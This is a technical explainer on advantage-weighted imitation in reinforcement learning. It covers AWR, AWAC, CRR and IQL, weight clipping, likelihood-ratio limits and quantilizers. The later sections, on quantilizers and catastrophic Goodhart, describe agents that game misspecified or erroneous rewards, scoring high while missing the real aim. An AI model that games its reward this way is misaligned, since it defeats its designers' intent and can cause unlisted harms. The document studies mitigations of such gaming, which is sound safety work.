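# Exponentiated-advantage weighting, weight clipping and the limit on likelihood ratios

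## Weighted imitation, likelihood ratios and quantilizers

Exponentiated-advantage weighting is a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards. It starts from a record of what people or an earlier program did in various situations and how well each action went. A new system then learns to imitate these actions, giving each one a weight that grows exponentially with how much better it went than usual. Most methods of this kind also cap the largest weights, which is called clipping.

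If the recorded behaviour was acceptable on the whole, a system that stays close to it will probably be acceptable too, including in respects that nobody thought to put into the reward. The weights move the system away from the recorded behaviour and towards whatever the reward favours. The further they can move it, the less protection imitation provides. For a single decision, this distance can be measured exactly.

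### One junction, three routes

Suppose a courier firm wants a program to choose its routes and has logs of what its couriers did. At one junction, a courier can take the main road, take a back street or cut across a rail yard. These three options are the *actions*, a. The *state*, s, is the junction and anything else that affects the choice, such as the hour and the traffic. Each step brings a reward, which here measures only speed. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, usually discounted so that later ones count less. A *policy*, π(a|s), assigns a probability to each action in each state. The policy that produced the logs is the *behaviour policy*, μ(a|s), which at this junction is 75% main road, 24% back street and 1% rail yard.

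The expected return is 9.6 points after the main road, 11 after the back street and 16 after the rail yard. To judge whether a return is good, we compare it with a *baseline*, a single number for each state. The most natural baseline is the behaviour policy's average return from that state, which at the junction is 0.75 × 9.6 + 0.24 × 11 + 0.01 × 16 = 10. The *advantage* of an action, A(s,a), is its expected return minus the baseline, so the main road has an advantage of −0.4, the back street +1 and the rail yard +6.

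Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) use the same quantities in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*. They fit the baseline to logged returns by regression and subtract it from the return estimated for each logged action. The return of one trip is only a noisy sample of the expected return, and the numbers above don't include that noise.

### From copying to weighted copying

Plain imitation trains the policy by maximum likelihood, making the logged actions as probable as possible by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the logs. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any action probabilities in each state, the maximum is at π = μ, so the program reproduces the couriers' frequencies and does exactly as well as they did on average.

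Weighted imitation changes one thing: it multiplies each logged action's log-probability by a *weight*, w = exp(A/β). The positive number β is the *temperature*. An action with zero advantage has weight 1 and counts as a single record, as before. Take 10,000 records from the junction and set β = 1:

| Action | Records | Advantage | Weight | Records × weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 7,500 | −0.4 | 0.67 | 5,027 | 9.7% |
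| Back street | 2,400 | +1 | 2.72 | 6,524 | 12.6% |
| Rail yard | 100 | +6 | 403.43 | 40,343 | 77.7% |

Training on weighted records is the same as plain imitation of a log in which the hundred rail-yard trips appear some forty thousand times. The shares in the last column are therefore the policy that the program would learn. In general this *weighted target* is

μ(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/β) / Z(s),

where the *normaliser* Z(s) is the average weight in the state under the behaviour policy (5.19 at the junction) and makes the probabilities add up to one. The weighted target is the policy that maximises expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from μ, the KL divergence being the average, under the new policy, of log(π/μ). Peng and colleagues reach it from a neighbouring problem, in which the KL divergence may not exceed a set amount and β is the multiplier attached to that constraint,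 although in their implementation they simply fix β.

A higher temperature flattens the weights. At β = 2 the rail yard's share falls to about 17%, with 33% for the back street and 51% for the main road. As β grows, the weighted target approaches μ, and as β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the best action in the logs. An action that the couriers never took has zero probability at every β, because its weight multiplies a probability of zero.

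The baseline does not affect the weighted target, because subtracting the same number from every return in a state multiplies all the weights there by a common factor, which division by Z(s) removes. It still matters in training, because one network has to fit all the states, and without a baseline the records from states with high returns would far outweigh the rest. Peng and colleagues found in their experiments that the baseline was crucial. Clipping also makes the baseline matter, because it compares each raw weight with a fixed number, so the common factor no longer cancels.

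Much of the method's appeal is practical, since the baseline and the policy can both be fitted by ordinary supervised learning on a fixed set of logs, without collecting more data.

### What a limit on the likelihood ratio buys

The rail yard's share of choices rose from 1% to nearly 78%. The *likelihood ratio* measures this change by dividing an action's learned probability by its probability under the behaviour policy. For the weighted target it equals w/Z(s), which at β = 1 is 77.7 for the rail yard, 0.52 for the back street and 0.13 for the main road. The back street loses probability despite its positive advantage because the rail yard's large weight raises the average weight, Z(s), above the back street's own.

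A *ratio limit* is a number ρ such that π(a|s) ≤ ρ μ(a|s) for every action in the state. It matters because of one line of algebra. Let C(a) be the expected cost of taking action a in that state, for any cost that is never negative, and sum over the actions:

Σ π(a|s) C(a) ≤ Σ ρ μ(a|s) C(a) = ρ Σ μ(a|s) C(a).

The expected cost under the new policy is at most ρ times the expected cost under the old one. If the couriers' choices at the junction lead to a serious accident once in 100,000 decisions, and ρ is 100, the program's choices lead to a serious accident at most once in 1,000 decisions.

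The inequality holds for any non-negative cost C, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible harms, model them or recognise them when they happen. The designer does need the ratio limit, which depends only on two probability distributions, and some confidence that the recorded behaviour seldom causes harm. The second requirement can be demanding, because a factor of 100 is harmless at a base rate of one in a billion but may be intolerable at one in a thousand. For harms too rare to have appeared in any log, the base rate is a matter of judgement.

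In the example, the reward measures speed and ignores trains. Suppose one yard crossing in 1,000 ends in an accident and the other routes are safe. The couriers cross the yard once in a hundred decisions, so their accident rate is 1 in 100,000. A program that always crosses has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.01 = 100 for the yard and an accident rate of 1 in 1,000, exactly the maximum the inequality allows. The weighted target at β = 1 has an accident rate of about 1 in 1,300. If the danger were on the main road instead, the same target would cut the accident rate to roughly an eighth of the couriers'. The factor ρ therefore describes a worst case that can occur. If ρ is the largest ratio in the state and the cost falls only on the action with that ratio, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

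A finite ratio limit ρ also has to exist. There is none if the program gives any probability to an action the couriers never took, and the cost of that action can be anything. The problem is worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. The behaviour policy then gives each exact angle zero probability, so a program that always outputs one angle has no ratio limit. Adding a term to the program's objective that rewards resemblance to the demonstrations does not help if the program still chooses a single action. The weighted target avoids this problem because it spreads its probability over everything the behaviour policy does.

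### Quantilizers

In AI safety, the limit on likelihood ratios is best known from the *quantilizer*, an agent designed around it. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. She was concerned about the standard idealisation of an AI system as an agent that picks whatever action has the highest expected utility. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper*, gives the example of such an agent whose only task is to win money on the stock market, and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash along the way. The utility function leaves things out, and a maximiser tends to choose extreme actions, where the omissions are most likely to matter.

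Taylor's remedy, the quantilizer, keeps the utility function but does not simply choose the best action. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, for instance the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. Bizarre actions are rare in that distribution and stay fairly rare after the selection. According to MIRI's summary, an agent that settles for "good enough", which is an older idea, might build a maximiser, since a maximiser will certainly meet that standard. A quantilizer will tend not to, provided that building a maximiser is unusual under the trusted distribution.

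*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the definition of a *q-quantilizer* for a finite set of actions. The quantilizer goes through the actions from highest utility to lowest, giving each one probability μ(a)/q, where μ is the trusted distribution, until the next action would push the total past 1. That action gets the remaining probability, and every action below it gets zero. At the junction, with speed as the utility and q = 0.1, the rail yard gets 0.01/0.1 = 10%. The back street would get 240% by the same division, so it gets the remaining 90%, and the main road gets nothing.

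A quantilizer needs a rule for actions of equal utility at the threshold. Carey, following Taylor, orders them arbitrarily. If the back street were split into a north lane (16% of the couriers' choices) and a south lane (8%) with identical returns, the result would depend on that order. The north lane would get the whole 90% if it ranked higher. If the south lane ranked higher, it would get 80% and the north lane would get 10%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes this dependence by sharing the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probability, which gives the north lane 60% and the south lane 30%.

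Under either rule the ratio limit is 1/q. Actions above the threshold have a likelihood ratio of 1/q, and actions below it have a ratio of zero. An action at the threshold gets the remaining probability, which is at most μ(a)/q. The cost inequality then applies with ρ = 1/q, so the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. At q = 1 the agent is a pure imitator, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions that have some probability under μ. The highest ratio can be below the limit. With q = 0.005 the limit is 200, but the agent at the junction always crosses the rail yard with a ratio of 100, because no policy can have a higher ratio than one divided by the action's base probability. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* recounts Taylor's proof that no other policy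 with the same ratio limit attains a higher expected utility.

The quantilizer's guarantee requires costs to be non-negative. Carey treats true performance as the stated reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part can never be positive, it is a pure cost, and the quantilizer loses at most k/q on it. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the inequality still applies to c minus the hidden part, which is non-negative, and the bound on the loss becomes (k + c)/q − c. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, this bound is 10 when c is 0 and 55 when c is 5. The bound grows because the demonstrations may contain frequent harms that occasional large benefits offset in the average, and a new policy can multiply the harms while dropping the benefits. If hidden benefits have no upper bound, the guarantee disappears for every policy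 except exact imitation.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a version of Hopper, the stated reward was for leaning forward, but the real aim was for a one-legged robot to move forward without falling. In all three tasks, reinforcement learners trained on the stated rewards scored well on those rewards but badly on the real aims, and the quantilizers beat them on the real aims. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two tasks. The evidence is weak because each setting had only five training runs, but the pattern fits a guarantee that limits losses but does not ensure gains.

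Taylor cautions that quantilizers depend heavily on how the designer specifies the trusted distribution, and she showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Peng and colleagues introduced weight clipping because the weights can occasionally become so large that the gradients, the adjustments training makes to the network, explode. Safety was not part of their reasoning. They replaced each weight w with min(w, c), where c now stands for a fixed *clip threshold*. At the junction, a threshold of 20 would reduce the rail yard's weight from 403 to 20. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the learned policy takes an action, is the weight divided by Z(s). Clipping caps the weight, but Z(s) changes when the weights do. Does clipping the weights also limit the ratio, and if so, to what value?

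## How AWR, AWAC, CRR and IQL set their weights

A clip acts on the weight exp(A/β), so its effect depends on how a method estimates the advantage and how large its temperature is. AWR, AWAC, CRR and IQL, four methods from 2019 to 2021, make these choices differently. Their policy losses otherwise agree. Each method trains the policy to maximise the average, over the recorded states and actions, of

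min(exp(Â(s,a)/β), c) · log π(a|s),

where Â is the estimated advantage. A method without a clip has c = ∞.

Exponential weighting is older than all four methods. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal's reward-weighted regression (2007) used the exponential of the return, with no baseline. MARWIL (2018), a method for imitation learning from fixed logs, subtracted a learned state value from the return before taking the exponential, as AWR does.

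### AWR: the return that followed

Peng and colleagues value a recorded action by the return that followed it. Before clipping, the AWR policy maximises the average of

exp((R − V(s))/β) · log π(a|s),

where R is that return and V(s) is the baseline network, which with enough data predicts the average return in each state.

In most of Peng and colleagues' experiments, the learning program generates its own records. In each round, the current policy acts for about 2,000 steps, and the program adds the new records to a buffer of the latest 50,000 and updates both networks on the buffer. The behaviour policy μ is therefore a mixture of recent versions of the learned policy, and V(s) estimates the average return of that mixture. To learn from a fixed set of logs, they put the logs in the buffer and change nothing else.

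To reduce the noise in single returns, Peng and colleagues estimate R with TD(λ), which blends the observed rewards with the network's predictions for later states. The remaining noise raises an action's average weight. At β = 1, a return one unit above average gets a weight of 2.72 and a return one unit below gets 0.37. An action that produces each of these half the time has an average weight of 1.54, while an action that always produces the average return has a weight of 1. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that putting a single return in the exponent biases the weights, but they found it effective in their experiments.

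The bias can favour the worse of two actions. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a gamble has a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance and a safe action always has a reward of 0.9. Two thirds of the records are gambles, so winning gambles and safe actions each make up a third of the records. Each winning gamble has a larger weight than a safe action, so the gamble gets more probability at every temperature. At AWR's published setting of β = 0.05, it gets 88%. If the weights used expected returns instead, the safe action would get more than 99.9%.

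AWR also clips weights at 20. At β = 0.05, the weights of both the lucky gambles and the safe records exceed that limit, so clipping would split the probability evenly between the gamble and the safe action. Weighting by expected return favors the safe action only if the temperature is low enough. At β = 1, the setting Wang and colleagues use, the gamble would still get 57% of the probability, because it starts with twice as many records and its expected return is only 0.4 lower.

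### AWAC and CRR: a critic for the current policy

Instead of observed returns, a method can use a *critic*, a network Q(s,a) that predicts the expected return after an action. Training moves each prediction towards the reward at that step plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Averaging over many records removes much of the effect of luck, and the critic can estimate how well the current policy would do even though other policies produced the records.

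Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *AWAC*, use a critic for robots that first learn from existing data and then continue to practise. AWAC stands for advantage weighted actor critic. Its policy maximises the average of

exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β) · log π(a|s),

where V(s) is now the average of Q over the actions that the current policy would take in the state. (They write λ for the temperature.) In their tests on a simulated running robot, methods that relied on observed returns, AWR among them, learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a critic.

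CRR, the method of Wang and colleagues, learns from fixed logs only. Its exponential variant estimates the advantage as

Â(s,a) = Q(s,a) − (1/m) Σ Q(s,aⱼ),

with m = 4 actions aⱼ drawn from the current policy, and maximises the average of min(exp(Â/β), 20) · log π(a|s). Both papers describe the two policy updates as equivalent, apart from CRR's clip. CRR also has a binary variant, which copies actions with a positive advantage and ignores the rest.

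In both methods, the baseline changes during training because it depends on the current policy. Suppose the critic's values at the courier's junction stay at 9.6 for the main road, 11 for the back street and 16 for the rail yard. If the policy starts as a copy of the couriers, the baseline is 10 and the yard's weight is 403 at β = 1. Once the policy chooses the back street and the yard equally often, the baseline is 13.5 and the yard's weight is 12. The other two weights shrink by the same factor of 33, so without a clip the weighted target stays the same. A clip at 20 would reduce the yard's weight at the start but not after this change.

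In practice the critic's values also change, and some of the changes are errors. As a policy improves, fewer recorded actions should be better than its own. Wang and colleagues instead found that the share of recorded actions passing a strict version of the binary filter rose as performance improved. They attribute this to the critic, which increasingly overestimated the recorded actions relative to the policy's own. The exponential magnifies such errors. At β = 1, overestimating an advantage by 2 multiplies the weight by about 7.4.

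Neither loss divides by the normaliser Z(s). Leaving it out gives states with large average weights more influence on the network, but does not change the weighted target. Nair and colleagues tried dividing by Z(s), estimated from ten sampled actions per record, on three tasks with a simulated robotic hand. Success after practice fell from 98% to 84% at turning a pen, from 95% to zero at opening a door and from 54% to zero at moving an object. They suspect that errors in the estimate outweighed the benefit of the correction.

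When the trained policy runs, CRR samples several actions from it and picks one with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β). CRR's clip does not apply to these weights, which have no upper limit. Wang and colleagues use this step in all their main CRR results. For a discrete choice such as the courier's, this step can multiply an action's probability by at most the number of actions sampled.

However, their test tasks have continuous actions, and the policy for these tasks is a mixture of five bell curves. At evaluation they switch off the random spread within each curve, so the robot chooses among at most five exact actions in each state. Like the program that always outputs one steering angle, this policy has no finite ratio limit, whatever clip was used in training.

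### IQL: an expectile as the baseline

AWAC and CRR both require the critic's value estimates for actions drawn from the current policy. Some of these actions may be absent from the logs, and the critic's estimates for them can be badly wrong. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, designed IQL to avoid these errors. It trains the critic and computes the baseline from recorded actions alone, using a statistic called an expectile.

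The *τ-expectile* of a random quantity X, for τ between 0 and 1, is the number m that minimises the average of

|τ − 1(X < m)| · (X − m)²,

where 1(X < m) equals 1 if X is below m and 0 otherwise. Squared distances to values above m therefore count with weight τ, and those to values below m with weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5 the two weights are equal and m is the ordinary mean. A higher τ makes it costlier to be too low, so m rises, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest possible value of X.

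For the couriers' choices at the junction, with the same returns as before, the expectile is 10 at τ = 0.5, 10.3 at τ = 0.7, 10.8 at τ = 0.9 and about 13 at τ = 0.99. Unlike a percentile, an expectile depends on how far the high values lie above it. If the rail yard's return rose from 16 to 100, the 90th percentile would stay at 11, but the 0.9-expectile would rise.

IQL fits three networks:

- The state value V(s) minimises the expectile loss above, with Q(s,a) for the recorded actions as X and V(s) as m.
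- The critic Q(s,a) minimises the average of (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))², where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor.
- The policy maximises the average of exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β) · log π(a|s), with the weights clipped at 100.

Kostrikov and colleagues multiply the advantage by β in the policy loss, so their β is the inverse of the temperature here. They keep V and Q separate because a single network trained on a high expectile of reward plus next value would overrate an action that led somewhere good by luck. The critic Q uses ordinary squared error, which averages over what happens after an action, so the expectile is taken only over the choice of action.

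The resulting advantage has a different meaning from AWR's. The critic's target contains V(s′), so its values reflect better-than-average choices at every later step. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of taking the best recorded action in s and at every later step. The baseline in the current state is also above the average. At the junction, with the critic's values held fixed, τ = 0.9 gives advantages of −1.2 for the main road, +0.2 for the back street and +5.2 for the yard, while a mean baseline gives −0.4, +1 and +6. The higher baseline lowers all the weights by the same factor, which matters only because IQL clips them.

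The policy does not affect V or Q, so on fixed logs the weights do not change as the policy learns. A developer can compute them all before training the policy. In AWAC and CRR, a record's weight can change whenever the policy changes.

### The published settings

The table converts the settings to one convention. Its fourth column is β ln c, the advantage at which the weight reaches the clip threshold.

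| Method and tasks | β | c | Clip starts at advantage | Scaling in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWR, all tasks | 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | Raw advantages in the formula |
| AWAC, hand manipulation | 0.3 | No clip in the formula | – | Division by Z(s) tried and dropped |
| AWAC, locomotion | 1 | No clip in the formula | – | As above |
| CRR, exponential variant | 1 | 20 | 3.0 | Baseline in place of division by Z(s) |
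| IQL, locomotion | 0.33 | 100 | 1.5 | Rewards divided by the gap between the best and worst returns in the logs |
| IQL, ant mazes | 0.1 | 100 | 0.46 | 1 subtracted from every reward |
| IQL, kitchen and hand tasks | 2 | 100 | 9.2 | No rescaling described |

IQL uses τ = 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 elsewhere. The mazes need the higher value because their logs contain few or no good complete routes, so the policy has to join parts of several routes. For CRR, Wang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 3 on a few tasks and saw little effect.

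The temperatures are not directly comparable, because β is in the same units as the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten without changing β makes the advantages ten times as large, which has the same effect as dividing β by ten. For the same reason, IQL's locomotion temperature is relative to the spread of returns in each dataset.

AWR's temperature of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of its advantages. Peng and colleagues used it for every task, although AWR's final returns ranged from 229 in a lunar landing game to 9,136 for a running robot. If the raw advantages were on the scale of the robot's returns, most actions would probably be more than 0.15 above or below the baseline. Those above would have their weights clipped to 20, and those below would have weights under 0.05. The clipped exponential would then work much like CRR's binary filter.

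Some implementations of reinforcement learning *standardise* advantages, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. β would then be measured in standard deviations. If the standardised advantages followed a normal distribution, the clip with β = 0.05 would start 0.15 standard deviations above the mean and affect 44% of the records. With β = 1, it would start three standard deviations above the mean and affect about one record in 700. Anyone who copies a temperature and a clip threshold from one program to another therefore has to check whether both programs standardise.

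Normalising the weights by dividing each one by the training batch's average leaves their proportions unchanged if it happens after clipping, but changes which records reach the threshold if it happens before.

### Why the methods clip

Peng and colleagues clipped the weights because of exploding gradients, which result from the form of the loss. Each record's gradient makes its action more probable, and the size of that gradient is proportional to the record's weight. At β = 0.05, an advantage of 1 gives a weight of about 485 million. One such record in a batch of 256 would dominate the update and could make the network much worse in a single step.

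Wang and colleagues say only that they clip the weights at 20 "for stability". Kostrikov and colleagues give no reason for their threshold of 100, which they take from a 2021 paper by David Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The AWAC formula has no clip, but Nair and colleagues cap the critic's output at zero in the hand tasks, where no reward is positive, so any prediction above zero must be an error. They report that this made training slightly more stable.

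None of these reasons involves a ratio limit, and none of the papers derives its threshold from an acceptable level of risk. The closest is a proof by Wang and colleagues that CRR is "safe" when a table can hold the probability of every action in every state. Here "safe" means that the policy never takes an action that is missing from the logs. This is true of any weighted target, clipped or not, and it does not restrict how often the policy takes an action that is rare in the logs. The couriers occasionally crossed the rail yard, so a policy that crosses it every time would be safe in this sense.

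## What the temperature alone guarantees

Without a clip, only the temperature β restrains the weights. The likelihood ratio of an action is then exp(A(s,a)/β)/Z(s). Since the baseline cancels, the ratio depends only on the expected returns Q:

π(a|s)/μ(a|s) = 1 / Σ μ(b|s) exp(−(Q(a) − Q(b))/β),

where the sum runs over all actions b, including a itself. The ratio depends on how much better a is than each alternative, measured in units of β.

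### Limits from rarity and from range

Every term in the sum is positive and the term for a is μ(a|s), so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/μ(a|s). This trivial limit holds for any policy. At the courier's junction, the limit is 100 for the rail yard, 4.2 for the back street and 1.3 for the main road, at any temperature. It does not apply when actions are continuous.

The temperature gives a limit of its own if the advantages in the state span a finite range Δ from worst to best. No action then beats another by more than Δ, so every exponential in the sum is at least exp(−Δ/β), and

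π(a|s)/μ(a|s) ≤ exp(Δ/β).

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.05, the temperature in AWR, this limit is about 485 million. We cannot lower it if we know only the range. Suppose one action is better than all the others by exactly 1, and the behaviour policy takes it once in a trillion decisions. Its ratio is then almost exactly 485 million. If the behaviour policy instead takes it once in a million decisions, the trivial limit is the lower of the two, and the weighted target takes the action 99.8% of the time.

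To guarantee a ratio limit ρ in this way, β must be at least Δ/ln ρ. The junction's range Δ is 6.4, so a limit of 10 requires a temperature of about 2.8. At that temperature, the yard's actual ratio is about 8.

A second bound uses the weight of a single action. If the baseline is the true average return, the advantages average zero under μ. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality Z(s), the average of exp(A/β), is at least exp(0) = 1. The ratio is therefore at most the weight. At β = 1 the yard has a weight of 403 and a ratio of 77.7.

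This bound can fail when the baseline is above the mean, as IQL's expectile can be. At τ = 0.9 and β = 10, Z(s) at the junction is 0.93, so the yard's ratio of 1.81 exceeds its weight of 1.68. If a baseline network overestimates the mean by δ, the ratio can be up to exp(δ/β) times the computed weight.

Both bounds are useless if the advantages have no upper limit. If they follow a normal distribution under μ with standard deviation σ, the normaliser is exp(σ²/2β²), a formula that Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, list for normally distributed rewards. The ratio is then exp(A/β − σ²/2β²), which grows without limit as A grows, though more slowly at a higher temperature β. At β = σ, the ratio is 12 for an action three standard deviations above the mean, 90 at five and about 13,000 at ten.

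A developer also can't reliably measure the ratio from samples. For a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z needs about 10⁴⁰ samples. Most of the average weight comes from actions around ten standard deviations above the mean, which no real log contains.

### The reward scale changes the limit

Since β is in units of reward, the limit changes if the courier firm multiplies every reward by a constant and leaves β at 1:

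| Rewards multiplied by | Limit exp(Δ/β) | Yard's actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 602 | 77.7 |
| 10 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 100 |

The firm's preferences among the routes are the same in all three rows, but the program crosses the yard in under 2% of cases in the first row and almost always in the last.

Standardising the advantages removes this dependence on units but sets no fixed limit on their range. The advantage of an action with probability p can be up to √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is nearly 1,000 for an action that the behaviour policy takes once in a million decisions. At the junction, the yard's advantage is 7.1 standard deviations above the mean, and its ratio is 90 when β equals one standard deviation.

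### Ranks in place of returns

Replacing returns with ranks fixes both the units and the range. An action's rank is the probability that an action drawn from μ has an equal or lower return. Matrenok and colleagues use ranks to train language models. In their setting, μ is the model before this training, an action is a complete response to a prompt, and a reward model scores each response.

When returns vary continuously, the ranks under μ are uniform on [0,1], whatever the distribution of the returns. The normaliser is therefore the same in every state:

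Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

Matrenok and colleagues wanted this exact value so that they could fit the policy by regression, without estimating Z. It also gives a ratio limit. The largest possible weight is exp(1/β), and dividing it by Z gives

1 / (β(1 − exp(−1/β))).

The limit is 1.6 at β = 1, 2.3 at β = 0.5 and 5.03 at β = 0.2. For smaller β it is practically 1/β, so β = 0.05 gives a limit of 20. At the same β, the general formula allowed 485 million for a range of 1, which is the range of the ranks. The limit is lower here because the ranks are uniformly distributed. A fraction β of the behaviour policy's choices have ranks within β of the top, and their weights are within a factor of e ≈ 2.7 of the largest, which keeps Z large.

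The resulting policy resembles best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from μ and keeps the one with the highest reward. Matrenok and colleagues give the corresponding N as 1/β + 1. Best-of-N limits the likelihood ratio to N, because a response can be kept only if one of the N draws produces it. Replacing the rank with its logarithm makes the match exact. The weights become rank^(1/β), Z becomes β/(β + 1), and the limit becomes 1/β + 1. At β = 0.1, the limit is 10 with the rank and 11 with its logarithm.

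With only a few possible returns, the ranks are no longer uniform. At the junction they are 0.75 for the main road, 0.99 for the back street and 1 for the yard. At β = 0.1 the weighted target gives these routes probabilities of 21%, 75% and 3.5%, so the yard's ratio is 3.5. The limit of 10 still holds because, under this definition, gaps and ties can only raise ranks, which raises Z while the largest weight stays at exp(1/β).

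Ranking discards the size of an advantage. The yard's +6 counts no more than +1.1 would, since either value puts it first. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that the reshaped rewards may not suit every task, and they offer transformations of the ranks that give the rewards other distributions. One transformation makes the rewards normally distributed, which removes the finite limit again.

Computing a rank also requires a sample of μ's actions in the same state. Such a sample is easy to get from a language model, and Matrenok and colleagues generate between 1 and 20 responses per prompt. A robot's log may never contain the same state twice, so its developer would need a model of μ and a critic to score the sampled actions.

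### How errors grow in the exponent

Real weights use estimated advantages, so the range Δ in exp(Δ/β) has to include estimation errors. Overestimating an action's advantage by ε multiplies its weight by exp(ε/β). At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 multiplies the weight by 7.4. An action that should have had a probability of 1% then gets 6.9% rather than 7.4%, because the error also raises the normalizer Z.

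*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, applies the same algebra to pairs of outputs. If μ produces two outputs equally often, the normaliser cancels and the ratio of their probabilities under the weighted target is exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their estimated rewards. If the worse output has the higher estimated reward, the target favours it by a factor that grows exponentially with that difference.

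Even errors that average zero are harmful because the weights favour overestimates. Suppose all actions in a state are equally good and the critic's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. With accurate estimates, the weighted target would be μ. At β = 0.05, the target instead chooses actions that the critic overrates by 0.2 on average, or two standard deviations. The policy moves away from the recorded behaviour without improving. Rank-based weights limit this damage because no error can raise an action above rank 1. As long as the ranks are computed correctly from the estimates, the ratio limit holds however wrong the estimates are.

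Noise in single sampled returns also raises weights, as with the gamble that beat the safe action. If the noise is normal with variance σ², an action's average weight is

exp(A/β) · exp(σ²/2β²).

The noise has the same effect as adding σ²/(2β) to the advantage. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same bonus for uncertain rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models using a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

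The extra factor cancels in the ratio if all actions in a state have equally noisy returns, but otherwise it favours the noisier ones. At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies the average weight by 7.4, and one of 0.2 multiplies it by about 3,000. The larger factor has the same effect as adding 0.4 to the expected return, so the noisy action would still get a larger average weight than a predictable one whose expected return is 0.3 higher.

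In an appendix, Peng and colleagues attribute AWR's bias to the mixture of past policies in the buffer. Their derivation puts an average over those policies inside the exponent, but computing that average would require restarting the environment from the same state under each policy, so they use the single recorded return instead. Randomness in the environment biases the weights in the same way.

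Hahami and colleagues recommend reversing the sign of the bonus, so that σ²/2β is subtracted from the estimated reward. They derive this penalty from a worst case in which an adversary can distort the reward distribution but is penalized for doing so. Disagreement among several reward models can provide an estimate of the variance, but with five models that estimate has a relative error of about 71%. At β = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, an error of that size changes the weight by a factor of nearly 300. The penalty lowers the weights of uncertain actions, but it sets no upper limit on the likelihood ratio.

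### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The weighted target maximises an objective in which the temperature is the coefficient on a KL divergence penalty. A policy with a small KL divergence can still have a very large likelihood ratio for some actions, because the KL divergence is an average under the new policy, and such a ratio adds little to that average if the new policy rarely takes the action.

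*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an approximation: raising the probability of one action from q to a much larger but still small α produces a KL divergence of about α log(α/q). Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in a billion decisions and the new policy takes it once in a hundred. The likelihood ratio for that action is ten million, and the KL divergence is 0.15 (the approximation gives 0.16). Changing a fair coin so that it lands heads 77% of the time also produces a KL divergence of about 0.15, but the largest likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

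If the rare action is a catastrophe, a KL limit of 0.15 therefore permits it once in a hundred decisions, while a ratio limit of 100 permits it at most once in ten million. Even if the action were a billion times rarer, the KL limit would still allow it with a probability of 0.43%.

Language models offer more extreme cases, because a long string can have a tiny probability. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that a reward model would score highly and found one with a log-probability of −1,339.7 under the chat model they used as μ. A policy that produces this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like μ has a KL divergence of 13.35 from μ, and the ratio for the string is about 10⁵⁸⁰. The policy would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward.

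Peng and colleagues' constraint is looser still. Their derivation starts by limiting the KL divergence in every state, but that is intractable, so they limit the average over states instead. A state that accounts for one visit in a thousand could then have a KL divergence a thousand times the limit.

The gap matters most when rewards are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high expected reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction makes rewards above a threshold t more likely. Suppose the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds at least about 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.013 and a likelihood ratio of a million.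 Raising the probability of a reward above a million to one in a million also adds at least about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 and a ratio of a trillion.

If the extreme rewards are errors in the reward model, such a policy scores very well but achieves no more than μ. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. They sampled scores from two open reward models and found most of the distributions consistent with light tails. They also prove that a KL penalty can work well when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

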